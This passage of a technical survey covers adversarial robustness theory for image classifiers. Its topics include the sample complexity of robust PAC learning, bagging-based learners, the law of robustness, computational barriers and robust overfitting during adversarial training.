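Suppose that the data consist of $2n$ of the $3n$ inputs, all equally likely and all with the label $+1$. One classifier in the class has all its weak spots around the other $n$ inputs, so its robust error is zero. But $n$ training examples are not enough to identify this classifier. A learner can pick a classifier with no weak spots around the training examples, but all $n$ weak spots then lie around unseen inputs. If the $n$ examples are all different, there are $2n$ unseen inputs, and half of them belong to the distribution. On average, $n/2$ weak spots therefore lie around inputs in the distribution, giving a robust error of 1/4. No other way of choosing from the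 class does better on average.

The chosen classifier has perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy on the training set, but only about 75% robust accuracy on new data. For a fixed $n$, a larger training set would solve the problem. Montasser and colleagues therefore combined the classes for every $n$ into one infinite class, with an adjustment that keeps its VC dimension at 1. For any proper learner and any number of examples, there is then a distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

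Ordinary theory relies on a class with a small VC dimension producing only a few patterns of errors on a given set of inputs. Robust errors are not limited in this way because the attacker can alter an input differently for each classifier. The class in the example has a VC dimension of at most 1, but its robust errors can form a very large number of patterns.

Robust learning needs fewer extra examples when the attacker has a limited number of options. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) cites an earlier bound showing that if each input has at most $k$ permitted alterations, robust empirical risk minimisation needs at most about $\log k$ times as many examples as ordinary learning. For proper learners, a factor of this order is sometimes unavoidable. The number of alterations to a digital image is finite but very large. At the 8/255 limit,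 each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, so $k$ is about $17^{3072}$ and its natural logarithm is about 8,700.

### Learning by vote

An improper learner can easily learn the class robustly for any fixed $n$. Since no two classifiers share a weak spot, the majority vote of any three classifiers outputs $+1$ on every input, which is correct under every attack.

Montasser and colleagues showed that voting works for every class with a finite VC dimension $V$ and every perturbation set. Their learner runs robust empirical risk minimisation on many small subsets of the training data and combines the results by boosting, in which each round concentrates on the cases that earlier rounds got wrong. However, their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with $V$, and the learner needed on the order of $n^V$ training runs. They left open whether the exponential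 growth was necessary.

In the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser proved in August 2026 that, in the realizable case, a number of examples linear in $V$ is enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, published in September. For any perturbation set, the number is of the order of $(V + \log(1/\delta))/\eta$, as in ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri also matched the ordinary formula in the agnostic case, where Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. No general bound can be lower by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can change nothing.

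Both learners are forms of bagging, a method that the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains many classifiers on random selections from the training data and lets them vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri call their version binomial bagging:

1. Toss a coin for each training example and keep the example if it comes up heads.
2. Run robust empirical risk minimisation on the examples kept.
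3. Do this for every possible outcome of the coin tosses, which means for all $2^n$ subsets of the training set.
4. Give each new input the label that most of the resulting classifiers choose.

A single classifier may misclassify some altered version of almost every input, and the attacker can search for that version after seeing the classifier. To defeat a vote, the attacker needs one altered input that fools at least half of the classifiers. Voting would not help if all the classifiers failed on the same altered inputs, but the proof shows that, in the realizable case, such shared failures become rare once the training set is much larger than the VC dimension.

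### Why the vote makes few mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realizable case is short. They start with $n$ training examples on which some classifier in the class has no robust errors. For each example, they apply binomial bagging to the other $n-1$ and check whether the vote gets every permitted alteration of the left-out example right. They prove that the number of examples on which the vote fails, $q$, is at most $60V$, however large $n$ is.

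For each of the $q$ failures, we fix one altered input $z_i$ that the vote without example $i$ misclassifies. That vote uses the $2^{n-1}$ subsets that omit example $i$. Since it is wrong at $z_i$, at least half of these subsets, or a quarter of all $2^n$, give a classifier that is wrong there. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong on at least $q/4$ of the $q$ altered inputs. No classifier can be wrong on more than $q$ of them, so at least one subset in 16 must give a classifier that is wrong on $q/5$ or more.

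Each classifier produces a pattern of right and wrong answers on the $q$ altered inputs. There are $2^q$ conceivable patterns, but by a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension $V$ can produce at most $(eq/V)^V$ of them when $q$ is at least $V$ (here $e \approx 2.718$). So at least one pattern with $q/5$ or more errors must be fairly common. It must come from a fraction of at least

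$$\frac{1}{16\,(eq/V)^V}$$

of all subsets.

But such a pattern cannot be common. If a subset contains example $i$, robust empirical risk minimisation returns a classifier that is correct on every permitted alteration of that example, including $z_i$. A subset can therefore produce the pattern only if it omits every example on which the pattern has an error. At most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets omit that many specified examples. Putting the two limits together gives

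$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{V}\right)^V.$$

The left side grows exponentially with $q$ and the right side only polynomially, so $q$ cannot be large. With $V = 1$ and $q = 60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so 60 failures are impossible.

New examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so the share of failures when one example is left out also predicts the error on new data. A learner trained on $n-1$ examples has an expected robust error of at most $60V/n$. For $V = 1$, about 6,000 examples bring this bound down to 1%. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation set, because the proof uses only one altered input per failure.

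To make the result hold with high probability as well as on average, the learner repeats the procedure on successively longer initial portions of the training data and combines the resulting votes in a final vote. In the agnostic case, a fixed 50% threshold is too crude, so the learner chooses the threshold using held-out examples.

### The number of training runs

With 50,000 training examples, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits. A random sample of subsets is enough in practice, and the sample size needed depends on the dual VC dimension, which reverses the roles of classifiers and inputs in the VC dimension. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class that can produce every possible combination of labels as the input varies. The dual VC dimension is about $d$ for linear classifiers and grows polynomially with $V$ for networks of simple threshold units, but for some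 classes it is as large as $2^{V+1}-1$.

Montasser proved that learners that can obtain classifiers only by running robust empirical risk minimisation cannot avoid this extra computation. When $V = 10$, the dual VC dimension can be 2,047. There are then classes on which any learner limited to 2,046 runs has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even with unlimited examples. The proof constructs pairs of altered inputs with opposite labels that none of the returned classifiers distinguishes, so the learner has to guess. In ordinary PAC learning, a vote of three classifiers is enough. Robustness can therefore require much more computation in the worst case, even though it requires hardly any more data.

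### Why the Gaussian result still stands

The factor of about $\sqrt d$ that Schmidt and colleagues proved for the Gaussian model is consistent with the constant factor in the PAC theorem. The theorem compares the hardest distribution for standard learning with the hardest one for robust learning, whereas Schmidt and colleagues compare the two kinds of learning on a single distribution that is very easy for standard learning.

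| Data | Examples for standard learning | Examples for robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest distribution for linear classifiers | order of $d$ | order of $d$ |
| Gaussian model | 1 | order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ |

The first row follows from *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018), which defines an adversarial VC dimension as the largest number of examples that a class's robust errors can separate in every possible way. For linear classifiers under $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and similar limits, this dimension is $d+1$, the same as without an attacker, because an attack lowers the score of every example by the same amount and so adds no flexibility to the pattern of errors. This result settled a question that Schmidt and colleagues had left open, and it means that linear classifiers don't need a vote.

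In 10,000 dimensions, the worst-case guarantee for linear classifiers requires at least on the order of 10,000 examples, with or without an attacker. In the Gaussian worked example, robustness raised the requirement from one example to about ten, both far below 10,000. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues cannot conflict with the PAC theorem, because $\sqrt d$ is smaller than $d$.

The same explanation applies to the problem of Prach and Lampert, in which robust learning needs exponentially many examples. A class containing every possible rule for labelling the combinations of $d-1$ signs has VC dimension $2^{d-1}$, so learning it takes exponentially many examples in the worst case even without an attacker. Prach and Lampert's distribution, like the Gaussian one, is exceptionally easy for standard learning.

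Requiring robustness can also reduce the number of examples needed. Montasser and colleagues point out that if the attacker can turn any input into any other, only the two classifiers that give every input the same label can be robust, and a single example is enough to choose between them. The VC dimension therefore gives an upper limit on the difficulty of robust learning, and the number of examples needed for a particular perturbation set may be much lower.

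The theorem shows that robust learning does not always need more examples than standard learning, but it does not establish that 50,000 images are enough for CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks learn CIFAR-10 from far fewer examples than a worst-case guarantee would require, so images must have some structure that makes standard learning easier. If that structure helps robust learning less, as in the Gaussian model, robust learning will need more data in practice.

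### Easier goals

Some researchers have kept the number of examples down by relaxing the goal. In learning with tolerance, the attacker can make changes up to one limit, but the learner is compared with the best classifier under a slightly larger limit, such as 8.8/255 instead of 8/255. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, showed that one run of robust empirical risk minimisation is enough in the realizable case. The learner trains against the larger limit, then gives each input the label that the trained classifier chooses most often in a small region around it. This smoothing removes isolated weak spots like those in the 2019 example. The smoothing is also necessary, because fully proper learners can fail at VC dimension 1 even with tolerance.

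Their bound on the number of examples is linear in the VC dimension, but it also grows as the input dimension increases or the tolerance shrinks. The 2026 theorems need no tolerance and remove the dependence on input dimension, but they require many more training runs.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, changed the goal more radically by asking a classifier to be correct under most permitted alterations instead of all of them. Their training method, tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, needs considerably less computation than adversarial training. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues that learning with this goal needs no more examples than ordinary learning, whereas full robustness can require arbitrarily many. Since the 2026 theorems, the claim about full robustness applies to proper learners but not to learners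 that vote.

In the worked Gaussian example, the worst permitted change lowers the one-example classifier's score by twice its average of about 10,000, but a change drawn at random from the perturbation set typically moves the score by only about 150. The classifier therefore withstands at least 99% of the permitted changes on about 99.99% of new inputs, even though its robust accuracy is close to zero. Probabilistic robustness requires no extra examples here. It would be adequate protection against accidental noise, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker who searches for the worst change.

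### Limits for deep networks

The guarantees are too weak to apply directly to deep networks, because the VC dimension of such networks is enormous. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that it is of the order of $WL\log W$ for a common type of network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers. For a network with 10 million weights and 20 layers, $WL$ alone is 200 million, 4,000 times the number of training images in CIFAR-10. A bound such as $60V/n$ is then far above 1 and therefore uninformative. The bounds for ordinary learning are uninformative for the same reason. Ordinary networks still classify new images well, so the VC dimension cannot explain their standard accuracy either.

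The proofs also assume that robust empirical risk minimisation finds the exact minimum. In the realizable case, this means each classifier must be correct on every permitted alteration of its own training examples, but adversarial training with PGD only makes it correct on the alterations that PGD finds. Even this approximation takes a lot of computation, and bagging would require running it many times. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest investigating whether a vote of adversarially trained networks would narrow the robust generalization gap or reduce robust overfitting, the late rise in robust test error during adversarial training. It is also unclear how much improper learning would help real networks, since Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learners fail on any neural-network class of practical interest.

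The learner must also know the perturbation set in advance. Ashtiani and colleagues regard this as a major drawback, because a learner cannot know which alterations an attacker will use. They describe earlier work on learners that face a collection of possible perturbation sets. Robust learning is still possible in that setting under extra assumptions, for example if the sets are nested and the learner has access to a perfect attack, which finds an altered input that fools a classifier whenever one exists.

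Finally, the theorem guarantees a robust error close to that of the best classifier in the class, so the guarantee is useful only if the class contains a robust classifier. If every network of a given design had a robust error of at least 40%, the theorem could not guarantee an error below 40% for that design, even with unlimited data.

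## The view that networks are too small or robust functions too complex

A network that is too small to represent a robust classifier will fail under attack no matter how much data it gets or how long it trains. Some theorists suspect that robust classifiers exist but are much more complicated functions than merely accurate ones. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) assumes that images can be classified robustly, since people appear to do it.

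### Simple classifiers that cannot be robust

In Nakkiran's first example, each coordinate of the input equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and the opposite label with probability 0.49. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.5. Linear classifiers count as simple.

A linear classifier that adds up 10,000 coordinates is right 97.7% of the time, because the total averages 200 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100. The attacker can shift that total by 5,000, so its robust accuracy is practically zero. A classifier that uses a single coordinate is robust, because the attacker can't change the coordinate's sign, but it is right only 51% of the time. Rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding gives 97.7% accuracy with or without an attacker. The same rounding also solved the binary problem of Schmidt and colleagues. Nakkiran therefore suggests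 that robust training may lower accuracy because of the kind of classifier used, and that the task itself may not require this loss.

Rounding is simple, so the second example makes the robust classifier much harder to compute. As in Prach and Lampert's problem, the attacker can erase a faint coordinate that reveals the label, leaving only a string of bits. The label is a function $g$ of that string, and no algorithm can predict it noticeably better than chance in less than exponential time. Prach and Lampert's learner fails because it lacks the labels of unseen strings, but here even a learner that knew the definition of $g$ would not have time to evaluate it. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and proposes a more realistic version in which the function is hard only for neural networks of a certain size.

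### Robust on the training set but not on new data

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved a result of this kind for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They assume that examples of different classes are always more than twice the attacker's reach apart, as earlier work had found in real datasets. A perfectly robust classifier then exists, because it can label each input with the nearest class. Their result concerns how large a network must be to represent such a classifier.

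On the training set alone, a network of moderate size can correctly classify every permitted alteration of every example. For $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, about $Nd$ parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) shows that the number of parameters needed depends on how far the attacker can move an input relative to the distance between classes. When this ratio is small, robust memorization needs no more parameters than ordinary memorization, but it needs more as the ratio grows.

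New data can require vastly more. Li and colleagues constructed datasets that a flat boundary separates perfectly, but on which every network's robust error stays above a fixed constant unless the number of weights is exponential in $d$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the argument runs as follows:

1. Arrange points in a grid over the first $d-1$ coordinates, with $K$ points per side, spaced more than twice the attacker's reach apart.
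2. Give each of the $K^{d-1}$ points an arbitrary label, and place its last coordinate slightly above ½ for one label and slightly below for the other. Reading the last coordinate now classifies every unaltered input correctly.
3. Let the attacker move the last coordinate to exactly ½. A robust classifier has to work out the label from the position in the grid.
4. Suppose that networks with $M$ weights could do this with few errors for every possible labelling. A single design with on the order of $M^3$ weights could then represent all of them, and its VC dimension would be at least about $K^{d-1}/20$.
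5. The VC dimension of a network grows only polynomially with its number of weights, so $M$ must grow exponentially with $d$.

For inputs with CIFAR-10's dimension and a limit of 8/255, the grid has 15 points per side and, ignoring constants, the required number of weights has more than 600 digits. But the proof, like Prach and Lampert's, depends on arbitrary labels. Photographs don't have arbitrary labels, and people classify them well with brains of limited size.

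Li and colleagues also considered data that lie on a curved surface with only $k$ dimensions. The necessary size is then exponential in $k$ instead of $d$. Prach and Lampert estimate that $k = 28$ for CIFAR-10. With that value, and again ignoring constants, the lower bound is only about 360 weights, while the size that Li and colleagues prove sufficient is above $10^{90}$. The theory therefore barely constrains how large a robust network for CIFAR-10 must be.

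Even so, the contrast between training and new data resembles the one in the puzzle. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a network that would produce it. The network starts from an accurate but fragile classifier and adds a correction around each training example that covers only the inputs an attacker could reach from that example. The resulting network is robust on the whole training set. On new inputs, it is accurate but as fragile as the original classifier. Real networks must do more than this, because adversarial training also makes them more robust on new images.

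### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, related a model's size to its smoothness. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the Euclidean length of the change in the input that causes it. A small $L$ limits what any small perturbation can do. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and fits them so closely that it must have memorized some of the random noise in their labels. For a given amount of noise and closeness of fit, the law of robustness states that, up to logarithmic factors,

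$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A model with about $n$ parameters can fit the data, but a smooth fit takes about $nd$.

The simplest case of the proof has random labels of +1 and −1. When the input dimension $d$ is high, a smooth function is almost constant over most of a well-spread distribution such as a Gaussian, a property called isoperimetry. If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$, either the share of inputs where it outputs +1 or the share where it outputs −1 must therefore be smaller than about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that a particular function fits all $n$ random labels is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. This bound is nearly the best possible, because a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each training example, fits the data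 with a small $L$ and takes $n(d+1)$ numbers to store.

For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. A model with 50,000 parameters would have a minimum $L$ about 55 times as large as a model with $nd$ parameters. The minimum falls with the square root of the parameter count, so ten times as many parameters lower it by a factor of only about 3.2. The law is therefore consistent with slow gains from larger networks.

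Bubeck and Sellke count 14 million ImageNet images of about 200,000 numbers each, so $nd$ is almost 3 trillion. However, neighbouring pixels are closely related, and photographs may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. For suitably curved surfaces, the law has been proved with the surface's dimension in place of $d$. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that ImageNet's effective dimension is about a hundredth of its pixel count or somewhat lower, and estimated that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so they might have been too small.

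The same reasoning gave a fairly good estimate for MNIST. An effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends heavily on the effective dimension. They cite one estimate of about 40, which would require only 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. With 28 dimensions, CIFAR-10 would require 1.4 million parameters. These figures could be too low, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Because the effective dimension can be adjusted so much, the law is hard to refute using photographs.

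Later work has extended the law to more kinds of data and network:

- Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a version for any bounded data, but its bound is $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor of $d$ that makes the original demanding.
- Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, recovered the full bound for data that are less tightly concentrated than a Gaussian, provided the model is not too large relative to the number of examples.
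- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer ReLU networks. With three layers the limit is necessary, since Bubeck and Sellke found networks with huge weights that break the law.

### From smoothness to robust accuracy on new data

The law concerns how closely a model fits its training data and how smooth it is. It doesn't directly concern robust error on new data, and Bubeck and Sellke left the connection as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies that connection for the squared error of a model's predictions.

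A smooth model that memorizes label noise must have a robust generalization gap. Suppose that noise makes an error of at least 0.10 unavoidable on new data, but a model memorizes enough of the noise to reach a training error of 0.02. Without an attacker, the gap is at least 0.08. If the model is smooth enough that an attacker can change its output by at most 0.1, its robust training error is at most 0.058, so the robust gap is at least 0.042.

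This argument can't explain why the robust gap on CIFAR-10 is about five times the standard gap, because the minimum it guarantees shrinks as the attacker gets stronger. From the gap, More and colleagues derive a lower bound on $L$ of order $n^{1/d}$. Ignoring constants, this is 1.004 for CIFAR-10, which rules out almost nothing. They also prove a bound for functions with small robust loss that depends on the attacker's reach, but it becomes strong only when the training set is exponentially large in $d$. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, so the link between a network's size and its robust accuracy on new data remains unproved.

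von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, adapted the law to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one label to another. They replaced $L$ with the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. A classifier that fits noisy data needs on the order of $nd$ parameters to make this distance large. They then trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of its training images. The average distance, estimated with attacks, grew with width and then levelled off. They suggest that it levels off as networks approach the best classifier their design can represent.

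Making a network larger is also not always enough to make it robust. Peter cites a proof that random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, stay fragile at every size in the setting studied, whereas another simplified type of network becomes robust at around $nd$ parameters.

### Robust classifiers that are infeasible to find

A robust classifier might be small enough to run but impossible to find in a reasonable time. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task where a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn a robust classifier, but learning it takes too much computation. The two classes are far apart within a few hidden directions. Along those directions, the classes' averages, variances and many higher statistics match those of a single Gaussian, so the directions are hard to detect.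 A simple linear classifier is accurate on unaltered inputs but not robust.

The proof covers algorithms that learn only from approximate averages over the data, which include gradient descent and most other standard methods. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many averages to become robust to even small perturbations. This is consistent with the theorem in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, which bounds the number of examples needed but not the computing time.

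A related construction uses cryptography. One class consists of random bit strings, and the other of strings from a pseudorandom generator, which no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones without a secret key. An extra bit reveals the class, but an attacker can reset it. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, built a version in which an efficient classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find it.

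They also proved a converse, that any task that is hard in this sense yields a one-way function, a basic tool of cryptography that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. They would be surprised if sorting photographs produced one, so they think it more likely that researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. However, their definition of hardness is strict, requiring a single efficient attacker that reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. CIFAR-10 is clearly not that hard, since adversarially trained networks do far better than guessing under attack, but it could be hard in a milder sense.

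*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) shows that learners can efficiently match the accuracy of the best robust function in a class, but the classifier they produce may not be robust. It is still an open question whether some robust functions can be learned efficiently only if the classifier is allowed to be non-robust. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proposes that computational hardness could also protect a classifier, if adversarial examples exist but take an attacker too long to find.

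### Why larger networks are more robust but still not robust

Larger networks withstand attacks better, as all these theories predict. But a network that was too small would also fail on its training set, and the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues fitted its training set fully under attack. The capacity explanation therefore depends on the stronger claim that networks of this size can't be robust on new images.

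The experiments with additional data are partial evidence against that claim. Adding unlabelled images made the SVHN networks of Carmon and colleagues considerably more robust. More images can't enlarge the set of functions that a network can represent, so part of the original shortfall must have had another cause. This result need not conflict with the law of robustness, under which the minimum $L$ rises with $n$. The law applies only to models that memorize noise, and a network of fixed size may stop doing so as the dataset grows. Bubeck and Sellke note that ending training early can avoid the law's conclusion in the same way.

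Larger networks may also fail to use their capacity. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), pushing image models towards more complex functions made them more robust to most gradient-based attacks, which is consistent with Nakkiran's argument. However, a preference for simpler functions could help against an attack that used only the models' output scores. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks were adversarially trained on artificial data with both simple and more complex predictive features, and they relied entirely on the simple ones. When the attacker was strong enough that perfect robustness required both kinds, training failed and the networks did no better than chance.

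## The view that adversarial training overfits

Schmidt and colleagues measured their 50-point gap on CIFAR-10 at the end of training. By then, robust overfitting has already lowered an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on new images, so part of the gap might come from training for too long. Measuring at the end makes sense for an ordinary network, whose accuracy on new images usually keeps improving for as long as training continues.

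### Robust error during training

Rice and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step PGD attack for 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust error on test images fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Standard error on test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so it did not reveal the rise in robust error.

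The same thing happened on other datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10:

| Dataset and limit | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Standard error at the most robust point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% |
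| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% |

The ImageNet result is the least reliable, although it looks the most dramatic. It comes from continuing to train a robust network that another team had released. The network's robust error had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points over the last five epochs. Its standard error, meaning its error on unperturbed images, also rose from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the decline was not limited to robustness.

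In robust overfitting, robust error on new images rises under the same attack used in training, with no sign of a problem on the training images. Mądry and colleagues saw a different failure in networks trained on one-step attacks, where a stronger attack causes errors even on the training images.

Since robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 started just after the learning rate dropped, Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules. Overfitting occurred with all of them, and none reached as low a robust error as the schedule with sudden drops. On SVHN, where the learning rate was lower from the start, overfitting began before the first drop. A low learning rate seems to allow the network to overfit, whether or not it follows a sudden drop.

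### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network as it was when most robust. Rice and colleagues showed that this old technique could match nearly all the gains reported until then for newer training algorithms. One of these was TRADES, which trains for accuracy on unaltered images and adds a penalty when an attack can change the network's output. Its developers had reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance over PGD training, but that result depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same type of network and under the same attack.

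Choosing the stopping point on test images would make the result look better than it is, but 1,000 images held out from the training set were enough to choose it. With a smaller network, stopping this way gave 46.9% robust error on test images, compared with 46.7% at the point where that error was lowest.

The researchers also considered whether the rise in robust error might be temporary. In ordinary deep learning, test error can rise as networks become just large enough to fit the training set, then fall again as they get larger still. This pattern is called double descent. If longer training worked like a larger network, robust error might eventually fall again too. The researchers trained networks of many widths and found double descent as width increased, with the widest networks the most robust. But at every width, robust error at the end of training was well above its lowest point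 during training. Longer training therefore didn't have the same effect as a larger network, so double descent doesn't explain robust overfitting.

Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Penalties on large weights left robust error at 53.0% or 55.2%, depending on the type of penalty. Blanking out a square of each training image gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images and their labels gave 49.1%. Adding the 500,000 unlabelled images of Carmon and colleagues largely prevented the steady rise in error, but the error varied a lot between epochs and averaged 47.1%. Combining those images with early stopping gave 40.2%, the only clear improvement over early stopping alone. This suggests that robust overfitting results partly from having too little data.

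### Memorizing hard examples

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to a small part of the training set. Adversarial training pushes a network to assign 100% probability to the correct label on every permitted alteration of an image. This target may be too strict for an image that already looks somewhat like another class. According to Dong and colleagues, the network learns the easier images first and later memorizes the hard ones, which makes it less robust on new images.

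Networks have enough capacity to memorize their training data. When Dong and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on the training set under attack. PGD training could not fit the random labels at first, but it succeeded when the researchers started with unaltered images and gradually shifted to attacked ones, so the initial failure was due to the training procedure, not the size of the network.

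Two further observations support their explanation. First, robust overfitting disappeared when the attacker's limit was small, as expected if demanding full confidence is reasonable only close to the original image. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports a much weaker effect at 2/255 than at larger limits. Second, nearly the same images were hard for two separately trained networks. The rank correlation between their losses on the training images was 0.85, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the images than from chance in one training run.

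To discourage memorization, Dong and colleagues kept a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalized new predictions that differed from it. This allowed the network's predictions on hard images to remain low-confidence. Robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell 7.7 points between the best and final epochs with ordinary adversarial training, and 1.0 point with their method.

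Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, tested the role of hard images more directly. They trained 60 networks of the same design, using six methods with ten random starting points each, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. They then built smaller training sets from images that every network had learned, and replaced between 0% and 20% of them with these hard images. As the share of hard images grew, PGD-trained networks overfitted more and lost robust accuracy on test images. The loss of useful training images can't fully explain this, because another training method kept robust accuracy stable on the same sets.

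The two teams disagree about what makes these images hard. Dong and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the dataset, because they think fully confident labels are wrong for these images. But Lee and Chung found that the number of such images fell from 8,979 for a small network design to 1,559 for a much larger one, so a big enough network can learn most of them. If these images cause robust overfitting, larger networks should overfit less, but Rice and colleagues saw significant overfitting at every width. Perhaps a small number of unlearnable images is enough to cause it, as Lee and Chung prove for a simplified network.

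*On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) cites contrary evidence from another team, which traced the effect to images with a *low* loss under attack and proposed removing some of them from training. Both remedies make it harder for the network to fit its training set perfectly, so the success of either doesn't prove which images are responsible.

### Mathematical models of memorization

In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li proved that adversarial training can lead to memorization even when a robust classifier exists. Each input in their model consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal that gives the class, and the others contain random noise. The attacker can cancel nearly all of the signal but cannot reverse it. Training a two-layer network then goes through three stages:

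1. The network learns the signal, which is enough to classify unaltered inputs correctly.
2. Progress on the signal stalls, because the attack leaves so little of it in the training examples that learning more would barely reduce the loss.
3. The remaining loss pushes the weights towards the noise in each training example, until the network can recognize every example by its noise alone.

A new example has noise the network has never seen, so robust error on new examples is at least about 50%, even though standard error and robust error on the training set are both close to zero. A simulation with 20 training examples gave 98.5% standard accuracy and 17.5% robust accuracy on new data. The 17.5% figure is less informative than it looks, because the attacker in the simulation could cancel the signal completely, so no classifier could have had robust accuracy above 50%.

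In Lee and Chung's model, the data contain two kinds of signal, and the network can represent only one of them. The network becomes robust if every training example contains the learnable signal. But if a few contain the other signal, the network can fit them only by memorizing their noise. An attacker can then add that noise to new inputs to overpower the learned signal, which raises robust error to about 50% even on examples with the learnable signal. However, the training attack can alter only the signal patch, while the test attack can alter the whole input, so the network is never trained against the perturbations that cause these errors. Real adversarial training does not have this restriction, so the theorem may exaggerate the harm.

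A third model may explain why limits on training help. *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (Zhang and Li, 2023) studies kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide networks. When attacks are small and complexity is not penalized, adversarial training tends towards a function that passes through every training value and is flat at each training point. If the points lie on a sloping line, this function looks like a staircase, and between the points it must rise more steeply than the line. Zhang and Li showed that it can therefore be both less accurate and more sensitive to small changes than the result of ordinary training, while adversarial training with a suitable penalty can be better on both counts. They view early stopping as acting like this penalty. However, the loss of accuracy in their model is on unaltered inputs, whereas standard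 error on CIFAR-10 did not rise during robust overfitting.

### Sharp minima

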